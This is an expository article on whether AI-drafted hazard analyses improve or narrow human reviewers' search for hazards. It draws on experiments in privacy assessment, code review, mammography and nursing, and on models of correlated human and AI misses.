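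Still, a review like this evaluates the draft and can't show whether it helped the experts. To find that out, the researchers would need to know what the same or similar experts would have found without the draft. The reviewers' verdict on coverage is also uncertain, because an expert can only report a missing hazard after thinking of it, and may be less likely to think of it after just reading a long, orderly worksheet.

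### Product developers assessing privacy risks

The best-controlled comparison with working professionals is about privacy. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that guides people through a privacy impact assessment, a structured report on how a product could harm people's privacy and what to do about it. They recruited 24 practitioners who develop consumer AI products but are not privacy experts. Half used a version in which GPT-4.1 suggested ways the product might be misused and examples of the risks it might create. The other half followed the same steps in a worksheet.

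Each participant assessed one product idea, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature for choosing who sees a post. They had 25 minutes to describe the three risks they thought most important, then 15 minutes to plan measures against them. Thirteen privacy experts rated the reports without knowing which version each participant had used. On a six-point scale, the LLM group's risks averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for the worksheet group. The LLM group's plans also scored about a point higher for how well they addressed the identified risks.

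The worksheet defined all twelve types of risk that the LLM version covered, so it provides the checklist comparison that the construction experiments lack. The LLM's advantage must have come from more than a list of categories, and its examples were specific to the product. One participant said some risks wouldn't have come to mind unaided, "but I know when I see them". Recognising a risk is easier than thinking of one, which may be the main reason AI help broadens an analysis.

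Everyone described three risks, so the study measures the quality of those risks, not how many of the product's risks people could find. Some participants also copied the LLM's suggestions into their reports unchanged, so the experts were partly rating GPT-4.1's writing, and clarity scores rose along with the rest. The study included no reports written by GPT-4.1 alone, so it can't show how much the practitioners contributed. The practitioners rated the two versions about equally useful, which suggests that a company can't rely on its engineers' impressions to judge whether an AI tool is improving their work.

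Several participants worried that the suggestions would influence their thinking. One wrote down ideas before looking at the LLM's, to avoid creating "bias in my head". Another checked that the report included the risks they had thought most important before seeing the suggestions. A third expected that less experienced colleagues might just accept whatever looked good. Lee, Yang and colleagues recorded these worries but did not test whether they were justified.

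At least once, the LLM's examples of misuse led a participant to think of one it hadn't listed. The social media feature lets users exclude groups from seeing a post, and the participant pointed out that a user might exclude a group but forget that other people can pass the post on. An AI draft could similarly prompt a safety engineer to think of a related hazard that the draft doesn't contain, though we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

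A small cybersecurity study found a similar result. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 24 people with a background in computer science, none of them professional security analysts, judged whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion. They missed fewer intrusions when they could consult GPT-4. But each person judged only two samples alone and then two with help. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 to treat every event as potentially malicious unless there was convincing proof otherwise. That instruction would reduce missed intrusions and increase false alarms even if GPT-4 had little ability to recognise intrusions.

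Tariq and colleagues also found that people accepted GPT-4's answers more readily when they were worded confidently, whether or not they were right. This could make a wrong severity rating in a hazard analysis hard to correct. Their task doesn't test the effect of omissions, because every sample was on the screen, whereas people reviewing a draft hazard analysis aren't shown the hazards it leaves out.

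### What a higher total can hide

A person can find more hazards with AI help and still become worse at finding the ones the AI misses. Suppose the elder-care robot has 80 hazards and an AI draft lists 55 of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Found among the 55 hazards in the draft | Found among the 25 hazards missing from it | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 30 | 10 | 40 |
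| Engineer with the draft | 52 | 4 | 56 |

The engineer with the draft finds 40% more hazards, the same gain as in the randomised experiment, but finds six fewer of the hazards the AI missed. If one of those six is the woman waking at night and fighting off the robot's arm, the longer analysis could leave her in more danger. The total would also be 56 if the engineer accepted 42 hazards from the draft and found 14 that the AI missed, perhaps because the draft left more time to think about unusual cases. Readers can't tell these outcomes apart if an experiment reports only the total.

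To separate them, researchers would have to save the AI's output and compare how well people with and without it find the hazards it left out. This is difficult when participants write their own prompts, as ChatGPT users normally do, because each sees a different list. Giving everyone in the AI group the same draft would solve this problem and be closer to how a company reviews an AI-written analysis. Researchers have come closer to this comparison in code review than in hazard analysis.

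In *RiskLens* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing the risks of AI products, 21 participants drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks before they saw any recommendations, and could revise it afterwards. Comparing the two versions can show what a person added or dropped. But it can't show what participants would have overlooked if they had read the recommendations first, because they had already done their own thinking by then.

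The value of the gain also depends on which hazards make it up. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace an EHS Professional*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports on AI's performance in a hazard-spotting contest held over several months. The AI did well on simple scenes, such as a worker on a ladder preparing to lift a load, but misidentified objects or their positions in nearly every month. Chaudhary and colleagues likewise found that LLMs were better at spotting falls than noise or awkward postures. If the additional hazards the students found were mostly familiar ones, ChatGPT helped them catch up with standard safety training. That is valuable for a student, but an experienced engineer may already know those hazards and need help with the others.

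A fair test would also compare AI help with other ways of improving an analysis. Pooling the two hospital teams' lists added two thirds to either one, more than the 40% gain from ChatGPT. This comparison is loose, because one figure comes from hospital teams and the other from students doing a different task. A second hospital team might need another 96 hours of professional time, while an LLM can produce a list in minutes, so the LLM could be better value even if it adds fewer hazards to the list. The company building the robot would learn most from a trial in which some of its engineers get an LLM and others get a colleague or a few more hours, at the same total cost.

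## How reading an AI's list first can narrow a reviewer's search

Suppose an engineer is reviewing an FMEA that an LLM drafted for the elder-care robot. The draft has 60 rows sorted by component, such as arm, gripper, brake and battery. It has no row for the user waking at night and fighting off the robot's arm. No part has to break for that to happen, so it doesn't belong under any component. The engineer may be less likely to think of this hazard after reading the draft than if she had started from a blank page.

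Siddique argues that reading an AI's list first narrows a reviewer's search, and calls this narrowing the "competence shadow". The argument draws on two older findings about human judgment. Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency of later estimates to stay close to the first one, even when people have good reason to move away from it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports and overlook what it doesn't. Researchers first described it in aviation, where they documented operators making more errors with a computerised aid than without one.

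Neither finding explains what would happen during a hazard analysis. Siddique proposes three mechanisms in the reviewer's thinking, plus pressure from managers to finish sooner. The three mechanisms in thinking would have different observable effects, so an experiment could tell them apart, but Siddique did not run one.

### The draft sets the categories

The reviewer takes her idea of what counts as a failure from the draft's headings. Under "gripper" she soon notices that a worn finger pad could let a hot drink slip, and adds a row. The struggle at night doesn't occur to her, because nothing in the table prompts her to consider how a frightened person behaves. Siddique calls this scope framing. Hazards that fit the AI's way of dividing up the system stay easy to think of, while those that need a different division become harder.

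If reading an AI's draft first narrows the search, engineers who have read it will add hazards mostly under its headings, and their additions will resemble each other's. Engineers who fill in a blank FMEA will consider a wider range of hazards. The comparison has to be with a blank FMEA because FMEA starts from components, and so steers people towards broken parts even without AI.

Code review, in which developers comment on a colleague's code before it goes into use, offers some evidence that AI comments fall into fewer categories than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' comments were about improving the code or detecting defects. Human reviewers also commented on testing, asked questions to understand the code, and shared knowledge. A reviewer who adopted the AI's categories would therefore have fewer to work with. But the study didn't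 test whether reading the AI's comments makes people's own comments more like them.

Research on creative work comes closer to testing that. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues in which 94% of the toy designs that people made with AI overlapped in concept, compared with none of the designs that people made alone. This is a loss of variety across the group, though each person's idea may still have been good. Two other studies cited in the paper found that writing with an LLM improved individual texts but made them more alike.

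A loss of variety across a group would matter to a company that has two teams analyse the robot and then pools their lists. If both teams start from the same draft, the second list will probably add less, even if each team finds as many hazards as it would have found alone. There is less evidence for a loss within one person, though Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that people who used an AI image generator while developing ideas had fewer and less varied ideas. Even the group effect isn't consistent, since Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing AI-generated ideas made a group's ideas more varied. The tasks in these studies also reward originality, whereas a hazard only has to be real to belong on the list.

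### Checking rows uses the time for open search

Suppose the reviewer has eight hours. Each of the 60 rows contains a cause, an effect and three scores to check. At five minutes a row, checking takes five hours, which leaves three to look for hazards that aren't in the table. She is also likely to do the checking first, because it has a definite end and she can see her progress, while an open search may take an afternoon and produce nothing.

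Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking. Researchers could test this by recording how long reviewers spend on listed rows and how long they spend looking for new hazards. They could then give some reviewers extra hours for open search. Those reviewers should find more of the missing hazards if lack of time is the problem, but the extra hours should help less if the problem is the draft's categories, because the reviewers will keep looking in the same places.

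A randomised trial at Meta shows that reviewers feel obliged to check AI output they can see. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch to fix the problem. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, and the delay grew with the number of patches. Engineers said they felt they had to vet each patch before approving the code. Meta withdrew the tool, then tried a version that showed the patches to the code's author but collapsed them for the reviewer, and the delay disappeared.

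The Meta reviewers took more time, so the trial doesn't show that they looked less carefully at everything else. An engineer with a fixed deadline would have to cut something instead.

### Doubt about a hazard that only the reviewer has found

Suppose the reviewer does think of the struggle at night. If the draft listed it, she would take the match as confirmation. Since it doesn't, she may wonder why an LLM trained on far more safety documents than she will ever read left it out. She may suspect that the event is too unlikely or belongs in another document, and cross out her note. Siddique calls this confidence asymmetry, because engineers keep the hazards that the AI also lists and drop some that it doesn't.

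The finished table wouldn't show this, since a hazard that the reviewer dropped and one that she never thought of are both missing from it. Researchers would have to ask reviewers to think aloud or keep private notes, then compare what they said or wrote with the final analysis. If the draft causes this, reviewers will drop more of their own hazards when they have a draft that lacks them than when they have no draft. Some of those hazards should be dropped, such as a hydraulic leak in the analysis of an electric robot.

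Siddique cites no direct test of confidence asymmetry, only a related finding by Bansal and colleagues that teams perform worse when people misjudge what their AI can do. There is better evidence that people abandon a correct judgment when an AI openly contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

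Of the three mechanisms, self-doubt has the weakest support. A wrong rating on the screen influences people more than a missing row in a table, so a gap in an AI draft would probably cause less self-doubt. Software developers also seem willing to overrule an AI. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. Developers who reject most AI suggestions may also give little weight to what the AI leaves out.

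### A code-review experiment with planted issues

The closest test of whether people stop finding what an AI omits also comes from code review. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers, all with professional experience and an average of 11.4 years of programming. The researchers planted a total of 48 issues in Java and Python versions of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a noughts-and-crosses game. The issues ranged from misleading documentation to errors of logic, but the researchers avoided obvious ones such as a bug that crashes the program.

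Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked without help. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was generated automatically. The researchers wanted to see how people would behave with a far better tool than existed at the time. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

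| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review supplied | Complete review supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review | – | 42% (mean) | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

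Developers who started from ChatGPT's review, which contained 42% of the planted issues, ended up with 50%, so they found only about one in seven of the issues it had missed. Developers without help found half of all the planted issues. If those with ChatGPT's review had found half of what it missed, they would have reached about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%).

That calculation is rough because it combines a mean with a median. It also assumes that the issues ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the ones it found. If they were harder, the developers would have fallen short of 71% even without any narrowing. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check for narrowing by comparing the two groups on only the issues that ChatGPT missed.

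The experiment is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from ChatGPT's review. In a statistical model that adjusted for the program, issue type and developer's experience, having the review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double.

Tufano and colleagues also looked at where in the code people found problems. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371. In one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, compared with three such issues among three reviewers with ChatGPT's review. The average developer covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it, so the clearest loss, as with the toy designs, was in what the group covered together.

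The condition with the complete review gives some reason to doubt that every list narrows people's search. The supplied reviews listed four issues on average. Developers kept nearly all of them and reported 9.6 in total, so they added about 5.6 of their own. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues. About two of those would have been planted, which leaves about 5.7 others. Developers who started from a short, accurate list therefore found about as many other issues as those with no list. ChatGPT's reviews were longer, averaging 8.8 issues, and developers added about 4.7 to the ones they kept. They must have added fewer partly because ChatGPT had already listed issues they would have written themselves. Still, a long draft may narrow a search more than a short one, and an AI-drafted FMEA is usually long.

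The reviews' value did not grow in proportion to their length. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2 while the additional ones from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. For example, ChatGPT suggested adding more comments to code that was already clear but missed a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

Developers with a supplied review took longer on average than unaided developers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The longer average time fits the Meta trial and doesn't suggest that they cut their search short to check the AI's comments. The two groups felt about equally confident, with no statistically significant difference.

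No one seems to have published a replication of the 2024 experiment. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, still cite it as the controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewers' automation bias as a question for future research.

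AI reviewers have improved. Yang and colleagues tested them on known bugs in open-source projects, counting a bug as caught if it appeared in the first five comments. The best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 five months later. Results on one company's private code were up to 25.5% worse. A better AI leaves fewer issues for people to overlook, but people may also trust it more and search less. An experiment with GPT-4 can't show which effect is larger with current models.

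### Cancers that the software did not mark

Medical researchers have studied omissions for longer. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and a clinician, known as a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied what readers do when the software misses a cancer. The researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 with cancer. In 20 of those 30, the software had marked either nothing or only the wrong places.

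Twenty readers who used the software's marks recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers hadn't expected such a low figure. The cancers might simply have been hard to see, so the researchers showed the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. This group did significantly better, and the gap was widest for the cancers the software had missed. The readers with the software had instructions to examine the films as usual before looking at its marks, but this evidently didn't protect them.

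Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers at random, because they only planned the second group after seeing the first group's results. The groups were similar in experience and qualifications, but the second may still have contained better readers. The first group had also used the software in an earlier trial, where the software missed about a third of the cancers, and the researchers deliberately hid that it was now missing two thirds. The readers might have relied on it less if they'd had more time to learn how poor it was on these cases.

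That earlier trial had 50 readers examine 180 cases both with and without the software, and found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and found that the average may have hidden two opposite effects. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised the chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, which is less than one extra cancer for a typical reader. For the six most skilled, it lowered the chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about two fewer cancers for a typical reader.

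The evidence for this loss comes from six people, and the researchers divided readers by skill and cancers by difficulty after looking at the data. The loss is still plausible, because the software can only cause a reader to miss a hard cancer they would have found alone. Similarly, an AI draft could do most harm to the engineer who would have thought of the struggle at night. Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with experienced radiologists losing less than beginners. But those radiologists saw explicit wrong ratings, and long experience may help someone reject a bad suggestion without helping them notice a missing one.

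Later experiments had similar results to Alberdi's. *The message matters*, a study of how CAD software presents its results, summarises several in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software. A reader who looks at the film again may still see the cancer, but the reviewer of an FMEA has nothing in front of her that shows the missing hazard, so omissions could have a larger effect in hazard analysis.

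### Varying the quality of the advice

An experiment with a single AI tool shows how people perform with that tool's mix of good and bad output. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) used a method they call Joint Activity Testing. They chose cases on which the AI performed well, moderately well or badly, and measured how the people using it performed on each.

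AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account for general readers, describes a test of software that warns nurses when a patient is about to need emergency care. In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk, with notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and other patients low.

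Participants distinguished emergencies from other patients 53 to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Doing 100% worse means that they were no more concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients, and anything above 100% means that they were less concerned about the emergencies. Giving participants the notes on vital signs without the prediction had a similar but weaker effect.

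Some of the cases that the software got wrong were easy for nurses working alone, but AI Frontiers reports that nurses who saw its predictions didn't reliably recognise when they were wrong. Most participants were students, so experienced intensive care nurses might do better.

Researchers have begun similar work on doctors who use LLMs. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias with ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial's comparison between doctors who receive some erroneous recommendations and doctors who receive error-free ones. All the doctors have been trained in AI and can choose whether to consult the LLM.

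This design isolates the effect of errors in the advice. Showing that faulty advice is worse than none would require an unaided group, because the comparison group here receives good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below that baseline.

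The AI in these studies gives people wrong answers rather than leaving hazards out. Researchers could adapt Joint Activity Testing to omissions by starting from a thorough expert analysis of the robot and deleting rows. One draft might lack a few minor hazards, and another might lack everything to do with the user's confusion. Engineers would review one of these drafts or start from a blank table, and the researchers would count how many of the deleted hazards each group found. If the researchers also collected time logs and private notes, the experiment could test all three of Siddique's mechanisms.

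### How a list can widen the search

Reading a list can also remind people of things that aren't on it. One of the product developers in the privacy experiment thought of a new kind of misuse after reading an LLM's examples. Tufano and colleagues cite a code review experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing comments on the code helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A row about the robot's camera failing in low light could make the reviewer think about what happens at night, and she might then think of the frightened user.

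A draft can also free time for open search. The reviewer would need ten hours to write the 60 routine rows herself, at ten minutes each, and she has only eight. Checking the draft's rows takes five. Siddique's estimate of 60 to 70% therefore doesn't show that the draft leaves her less time for unusual hazards. That depends on how long she would otherwise have spent on the usual ones and whether her manager lets her keep the hours she saves.

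The mammography evidence is also mixed. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists identified cancers in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it, although the software marked the right place in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases. They also recalled more patients who had no cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%. The software may have helped them see more, or just made them more willing to recall patients. A safety team might accept some false alarms to find more real hazards, since an unnecessary row in an FMEA does far less harm than an unnecessary recall.

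Doctors may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received an LLM's assessment of the patient before the consultation. The researchers tried to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the LLM, but weaker evidence that they overlooked nothing, because a rare omission would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. The doctors also had the patient in the room, who could mention a symptom the LLM had left out.

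None of these experiments measured safety engineers reviewing a hazard analysis. Engineers often work in teams over several weeks, so a colleague who has barely read the draft might bring up the struggle at night in a meeting. But engineers get less feedback on what they missed than radiologists, who can find out from later tests which patients had cancer.

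## When a human and an AI miss the same hazards

An AI draft can narrow an engineer's search and still improve the analysis, if it adds more hazards to the list than it causes the engineer to miss. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI can make people safer this way. Zhou and colleagues, who built LabSafety Bench to test how well AI models identify laboratory hazards, concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. If a person is also checking, a hazard goes undetected only when both miss it.

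### An imperfect AI as a second check

Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If the misses are independent, knowing that the person missed a hazard says nothing about whether the AI missed it too. Both then miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6% of the hazards. Radpour works out three cases this way:

| Case | Person finds | AI finds | Both miss | Gain over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
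| Typical person, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 8% | 12 points |
| Typical person, average AI | 80% | 70% | 6% | 14 points |
| Tired person on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 70% | 15% | 35 points |

In the last case, the tired person and the AI together find 85% of the hazards, more than the typical person finds alone. These figures are projections. As evidence that such gains occur, Radpour cites medical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The benefit is large, but it doesn't show that the doctors' errors and the AI's errors were independent. To judge that, we would also need to know how often the AI alone was wrong and how often doctors ignored it when it was right.

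Radpour's argument depends on the person's and the AI's errors being at most weakly correlated, and Radpour says the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output. Radpour then asserts that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits, but the experiments on code review and mammography give reason to doubt this. The claim is especially doubtful in the night-shift case, because Radpour also describes people relying more on AI under pressure, and a tired person may be the most likely to rely on the AI instead of looking themselves.

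### How much overlap it takes to lose the benefit

Write *p_h* for the share of hazards that the human misses, *p_a* for the share that the AI misses, and *r* for the correlation between their misses. The joint miss rate, the share that both miss, is:

joint miss rate = p_h p_a + r √(p_h(1 − p_h) p_a(1 − p_a))

Researchers would find *r* by scoring each hazard 1 if the person missed it and 0 otherwise, doing the same for the AI, and correlating the two sets of scores. If the misses are independent, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to Radpour's multiplication.

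With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the square root is about 0.183. A correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the joint miss rate by 5.5 percentage points to about 11.5%, nearly twice Radpour's figure. Out of 100 hazards, the AI catches 8.5 that the person missed, compared with 14 if the misses were independent.

The joint miss rate can't exceed 20% here, because the person and the AI can't both miss a hazard that the person found. It reaches this ceiling when *r* is about 0.76, and the AI then adds nothing. The ceiling assumes the person still finds everything they would have found alone. If reading the AI's list makes them miss more hazards, the final analysis can be worse than one done without the AI.

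No hazard-analysis study seems to have measured *r*, but a study of a different kind of checking provides a measurement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models answer 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer, which was wrong on 37.5% of the questions. Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7%. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

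The correlation between people's and models' errors was 0.41. In the example with miss rates of 20% and 30%, that would mean both miss 13.5% of hazards. This is only a rough guide to hazard analysis, because the raters answered set questions and didn't have to think of anything missing, and because the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

The overlap was larger when people had AI help. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when Sonnet had suggested up to three possible answers. Overall human accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because people with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. By these figures, the share of questions that both people and Sonnet got wrong was 22% without help and about 28% with it. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't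 show that the help caused the difference.

### Shared misses without any influence

A person and an AI can miss the same hazards even if neither sees the other's work, because some hazards are hard for both to spot. Suppose the elder-care robot has 100 hazards. Eighty are ordinary, such as the battery overheating. The other 20 depend on context, such as the user waking at night and fighting off the robot's arm. The engineer misses 4 of the ordinary hazards and 16 of the contextual ones, while the AI misses 11 and 19.

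| | 80 ordinary hazards | 20 contextual hazards | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the engineer | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Missed by the AI | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Missed by both | 0.55 | 15.2 | 15.75 |

The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, and misses are independent within each class. For example, both miss 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of the contextual hazards. Across all hazards, the joint miss rate is 15.75%, compared with 6% if misses were independent overall, and the correlation *r* is about 0.53. The AI adds about four hazards to the engineer's list, more than three of them ordinary, and nearly all the hazards still missing depend on context.

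These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because LLMs in the construction studies did worst on the types of hazard that workers also tend to overlook.

Radpour mostly has lapses of attention in mind. A chemist who knows that static electricity can ignite a solvent may forget it late in the evening, but an AI doesn't get tired, so it's reasonable to assume that their misses of this kind are independent. An engineer may instead miss a hazard because they have never considered how a person with dementia behaves at night, and an AI trained on general robotics texts may have the same gap. Radpour's argument therefore seems stronger for routine laboratory checks than for analysing a new kind of machine.

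### What software engineers learned about independent teams

Software engineers faced this problem when they had several teams write the same critical program separately to make it more reliable. The programs run together and the system follows the majority, in the hope that the teams have made different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed why separate work isn't enough to make the failures independent.

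For each input *x*, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so on average they fail together at least that often. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

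Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so the probability of two tails would be 0.25 if the coins were independent. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. It is higher because tails on one coin makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition applies to both, even though the coins don't affect each other.

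A small variance can matter a lot when failures must be very rare. Eckhardt and Lee had little data, so they assumed a pattern of difficulty in which nearly 99% of inputs caused no failures. Under that pattern, a designer would need 17 programs to get the chance of system failure below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the experimental evidence. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written programs on a million cases and firmly rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Similarly, an AI could be a worthwhile second check even if the 6% figure is far too optimistic.

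A person and an AI work differently, so their difficulties may differ too. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. In the robot example, where hazards take the place of inputs, the covariance is 0.0975. Adding this to 0.06 gives the joint miss rate of 15.75%.

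The covariance can also be negative, in which case the engineer and the AI together miss fewer hazards than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose another AI misses 35% of the robot's ordinary hazards but only 10% of the contextual ones. It still misses 30% overall, but the hazards that both it and the engineer miss are only 3% of the total. A company comparing the two AIs by their overall scores would see no difference, although one leaves five times as many hazards undiscovered as the other when paired with the engineer. The only negative correlation Littlewood and colleagues know of comes from a rather contrived experiment. They conclude that designers have to measure dependence rather than assume there is none.

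By the same arithmetic, two engineers with the miss rates in the robot example would together miss 13% of the hazards. A second engineer would therefore add more than the first AI does, partly because the engineer misses fewer hazards overall. Adding a second LLM to the first may help even less, since LLMs share many errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 cases in which AI-written programs failed together, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

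A company could try to measure *r* on past projects, but the result might not carry over to a new one. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how shared failures vary. Suppose the same engineer and AI analyse a factory robot for which only 5% of the hazards depend on context. With the same miss rates in each class, *r* falls from 0.53 for the home robot to 0.27 for the factory robot. A company that relied on the factory figure would underestimate the overlap for the home robot.

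These models also assume that, for a given hazard, one party's success or failure doesn't affect the other's. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the models to clinicians who read mammograms with detection software. They warn that this assumption may fail if the clinician sees the software's marks while examining the films. It may also fail if an engineer reads the AI's list first, and Siddique's formulas are meant to quantify that influence.

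### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

The fish-counting method applied earlier to the hospital teams is called capture-recapture, and it works for any two analysts who worked separately. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes its use in software inspection, where the estimated number of remaining defects helps a team decide whether to inspect again.

Suppose an engineer finds 40 hazards, an AI finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The engineer found two thirds of the AI's hazards, so the engineer's 40 should be about two thirds of the total:

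estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unseen.

Now suppose the engineer reads the AI's list first. The engineer again lists 40 hazards, but 28 of them are also on the AI's list. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43. The two lists now contain 42 different hazards, so only one seems to be missing. But the robot has the same hazards as before. If the first estimate was right and there are 60, 18 are still unseen. Reading the AI's list first made the team miss eight more hazards, while making the combined list look nearly complete.

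The estimate can be just as wrong when the same hazards are hard for both the engineer and the AI to find. In the example with 100 hazards, the engineer finds 80, the AI finds 70, and about 66 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 85. The two lists together contain 84, so only one hazard appears to be missing when about 16 are. Estimating the ordinary and contextual hazards separately would be right in principle, but the engineer finds only four contextual hazards and the AI finds one, so the lists will usually have none in common and the formula would require dividing by zero.

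In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) tried the method on a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence had paid two competing contractors to develop proposals for the same land-vehicle equipment, and each kept its own list of hazards. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment, and a second auditor compared them again at the end without having seen the first auditor's results.

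| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

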